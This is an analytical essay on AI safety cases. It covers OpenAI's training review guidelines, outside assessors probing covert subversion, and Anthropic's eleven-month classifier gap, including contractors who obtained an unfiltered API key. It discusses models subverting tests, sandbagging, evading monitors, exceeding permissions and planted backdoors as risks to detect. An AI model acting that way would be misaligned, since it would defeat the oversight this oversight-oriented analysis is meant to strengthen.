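AI models can do some of this work quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misalignment chapter of its August report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model said one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents.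 Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them.

A fault a model finds this way is useful because people can check it. The model's approval is much less useful, since the chapter is about whether such models can be trusted. The review also covered only the misalignment chapter, so it did not test how that chapter fitted with the ones on weapons.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

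OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe a review process in more detail than most published policies do. The Indian Express points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or external deployment of a model. OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜淑情) gives the fullest account of the process. The documents have to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. After the training team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team then has to respond to the dissent.

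The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that this should count in their performance reviews. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

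During the run, a high-priority alert should automatically pause the affected job if nobody acknowledges it within a set time. OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false or stop the activity, so it relied on someone responding. Help Net Security reports that the company aimed to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so up to an hour could pass before staff had to stop the activity, or longer if nobody responded. An automatic pause would limit the delay when nobody responds, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and then let the evaluation continue.

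Other parts of the guidelines concern what happens when the case turns out to be wrong:

- The developer gives internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, access to the case, and gives auditors enough access to verify it.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect immediately.
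- The developer stores the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.
- The developer can trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, and remove the effects if necessary.
- After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with one element removed, or by running the model again from the same point. The developer publishes the findings and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

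OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them, and it expected to change them. Zvi thinks full adoption would put the company far ahead of where it was, but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's tendencies, which the accident argument depends on.

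### Which guidelines suit a release

Most of these ideas would also work for a release, with some changes.

| Training guideline | Use in a release case |
|---|---|
| Written dissent | Suitable, but someone outside both teams should also write one about the interaction claim |
| Individual vetoes | Suitable, if the person responsible for preventing misuse has one too |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Suitable in part, with smaller steps such as suspending one account or one tool |
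| Transcripts that nobody can alter | Suitable in part, because customers' privacy limits what the developer can keep |
| Access for auditors | Suitable, if some auditors may see jailbreaks and weapons questions |
| Tracing later uses of a misaligned model | Much harder, because customers may have trained on its outputs or acted on them |
| Published findings | Suitable, once the developer has repaired any weakness that attackers could use |

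The automatic pause needs the most care. Stopping a training run delays the developer and costs it money, but shutting down a public model could interrupt a hospital halfway through moving its records. The developer should decide in advance which alerts justify suspending one customer and which justify shutting the model down for everyone. It should also ensure that an interrupted task leaves the customer's data in a safe state.

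OpenAI has a separate check before release. In November, it said that a model needs one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves more room for discretion than the training guidelines, which send every case to leaders who can each stop the run.

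### Whether any outside assessor sees both arguments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can question the staff responsible.

| Assessor | What it will assess |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
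| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training are missing or could do better |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training runs |

All of this work mainly concerns the accident argument. OpenAI says that the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none of the announced scopes mentions misuse. As the work has been described, no assessor sees both the accident and misuse arguments for a release.

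Some of the findings could still matter to the misuse team. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo found that a model had subverted its tests, OpenAI would have to recheck any biology score that depended on the model doing its best.

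Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms limit what readers will learn, but readers should at least be able to see where something is missing.

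Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk findings have also tended to cover one subject at a time. METR saw non-public material when it reviewed the argument about automated research, but it didn't set out to judge the whole risk report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by August.

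One assessor could check how the accident and misuse arguments fit together without seeing all the evidence behind them. The assessor would need both conclusions, the list of shared assumptions and the evidence for each assumption. The developer could withhold the jailbreaks and the details of weapons, because the assessor would rarely need them to decide whether both teams had relied on the same faulty monitor.

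### Whether a safety case encourages false confidence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues report his view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop investigating once the argument seems complete. A long, orderly document may also persuade executives who would have questioned the test results alone.

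Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's complaint applies to safety cases done badly. They see no conflict between writing a safety case and collecting evidence, because writing one properly includes collecting evidence. That is a good answer in principle, but a company in a hurry may well write its safety case badly.

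A written dissent is a more practical reply, because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side. Clymer and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have examined risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution about two full competing documents, but a weaker objection to a short dissent that the safety case's writers have to answer. A developer can judge the practice by whether a dissent ever changes a decision.

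Another objection is that engineering is the wrong analogy. Engineers understand the many parts of an aircraft and the difficulty lies in managing how they work together, whereas a frontier model is closer to a single part that nobody fully understands. The people using the model, or the model itself, may also be working against the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, so the older practice gives less support to a case that has to account for an adversary. Using the same format as aviation therefore doesn't justify the same confidence. A developer can still use the format to show which claims depend on an adversary failing, and then pay people to try to defeat the safeguards behind those claims.

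Another worry is that developers will release models even when they can't make a convincing safety case. If so, requiring the document to conclude that the model is safe will probably hide the most useful information. An honest estimate of high risk would be more useful to the public and governments than a strained argument for low risk. The release process should therefore allow the writers to conclude that the case fails, and the developer should publish that conclusion if it releases the model anyway.

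### Whether a case at release comes too late

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that a safety case written at release can report only that testers found no problems. Months earlier, the developer had already made the decisions that shaped the model's behaviour, such as which data to leave out of training and which behaviour to reward.

Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues, whom they read as implying that arguments from a company's culture and training practices are relevant only to systems with low capability. They think such arguments may instead become more relevant as models become more capable and harder to understand, because it then matters more whether staff can report a problem and whether managers act on it. The July incident at OpenAI supports this view, since the June alert reached people who could have stopped the run.

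OpenAI's training guidelines partly meet the complaint, because they require an argument before training is complete. But a training case and a release case could still be two unrelated documents. To avoid this, a developer could make the training case the first part of the release case. Apollo's claim that training did not reward subversion, for example, would support the accident argument directly, and the developer would cite it in the misuse argument wherever that argument depended on the model's honesty.

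A safety case based on training won't cover everything that happens later. A customer may connect the model to equipment the developer hadn't considered, and even careful training wouldn't show what happens then. The people who maintain the case therefore need information from customers as well as from the training team.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, missed the lack of biological classifiers on its contractors' traffic, which none of its tests of the model could have revealed. About 133 million exchanges had gone through unfiltered by the time Anthropic closed the gap in April.

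The Next Web explains that the flag that had switched off both the blocking and its records was meant only for internal use. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Many of the companies that hired them didn't screen people well enough to stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of these companies.

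Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing the February report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains how the company found it. In April, an outside tip revealed a different problem. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets software use a model, and for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

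To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Transcripts that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
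| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either good or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about the other groups. Even if none of 30 random transcripts shows misuse, up to about 10% of the 378 still could, at the 95% confidence limit, and a malicious contractor could have hidden behind a red-teaming job. The 757 would be the place to look for a malicious employee. The search also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations. Anthropic could check this by counting how many of the red-teamers' known harmful requests it flagged.

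The search found no harm, but the gap led Anthropic to raise its rating for known weapons to "low" (Clubic gives the wording as low but not negligible) and to apply the new rating to February as well. The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. That reasoning is sound, because the original rating depended on knowing where the safeguards were running.

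It is less clear whether the accident argument relied on the same logging. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of the cyber incidents described earlier, not because of the gap, and said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The misalignment chapter has its own appendix on internal monitoring, which covers automated review after the event as well as blocking classifiers. Neither news account links the failed logging to that monitoring. A reviewer would want to know whether the automated review covers full transcripts or only those that a classifier has flagged. The contractors' transcripts survived, so a full review could have continued during the gap, but a review that depended on flags would have had nothing to examine.

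The gap could affect the accident argument in another way. The contractors used these platforms to rate the models' answers, and developers commonly train models on such ratings. Someone who could get hired to gain unfiltered access might also have been able to give dishonest ratings to try to plant bad behaviour in a later model. One person among 50,000 would probably have had little effect, but an organised group might have had more. Anthropic separately claims in its August report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and a reviewer should check whether that claim allows for how poorly many of the contractors were vetted.

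### What should reopen the case

A developer should decide before release which events will reopen the case, because a team that has just launched a product will be reluctant to decide this. The table gives a suggested starting list.

| Event | Argument to reopen | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Misuse, and accident if the jailbreak also removes limits on what the model does by itself | How long attackers now need |
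| More people attempt serious misuse than expected | Misuse | The number of attempts in the risk estimate |
| Someone copies the model through distillation | Misuse | Harm from copies that lack safeguards |
| Customers turn off approval prompts | Accident | The share of mistakes that nobody reverses |
| One error appears at many customers at once | Accident | Whether staff can stop every copy quickly |
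| The model exceeds its instructions in real use | Accident, and misuse if the safeguards rely on its obedience | Tests of whether it stays within its permissions |
| The model gains new tools, or the developer trains it further | Both | Every test done on the earlier version |
| Someone shows that the model held back in tests | Both | All inability claims |
| A monitor, log or grader fails | Both | Everything that either team concluded from its output |
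| Someone steals the weights | Both | Whether the developer can still limit misuse or shut down a copy |
| Researchers find a planted backdoor | Both | Training data, and who could change it |

When an event affects both arguments, the owner of the interaction claim should decide within hours whether to restrict the model while the teams recheck the arguments. OpenAI's plan for pausing training after a new finding is a useful precedent. If the owner is unsure which argument an event affects, it should reopen both, since an unaffected argument can be closed again after a day's work. The case also needs an expiry date, because attackers' tools improve even in a year when no listed event occurs.

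Some failures would never trigger anything on such a list. The contractor flag caused no alert because it had also switched off the records that would have produced one. To catch such failures, the developer can regularly test every route by which people reach the model, using a harmless request designed to set off the classifiers. A test request sent through the contractors' platform in May 2025 would have come back unblocked, eleven months before Anthropic closed the gap. The developer should do the same for accidents, by having a test agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action and checking that someone receives the alert.
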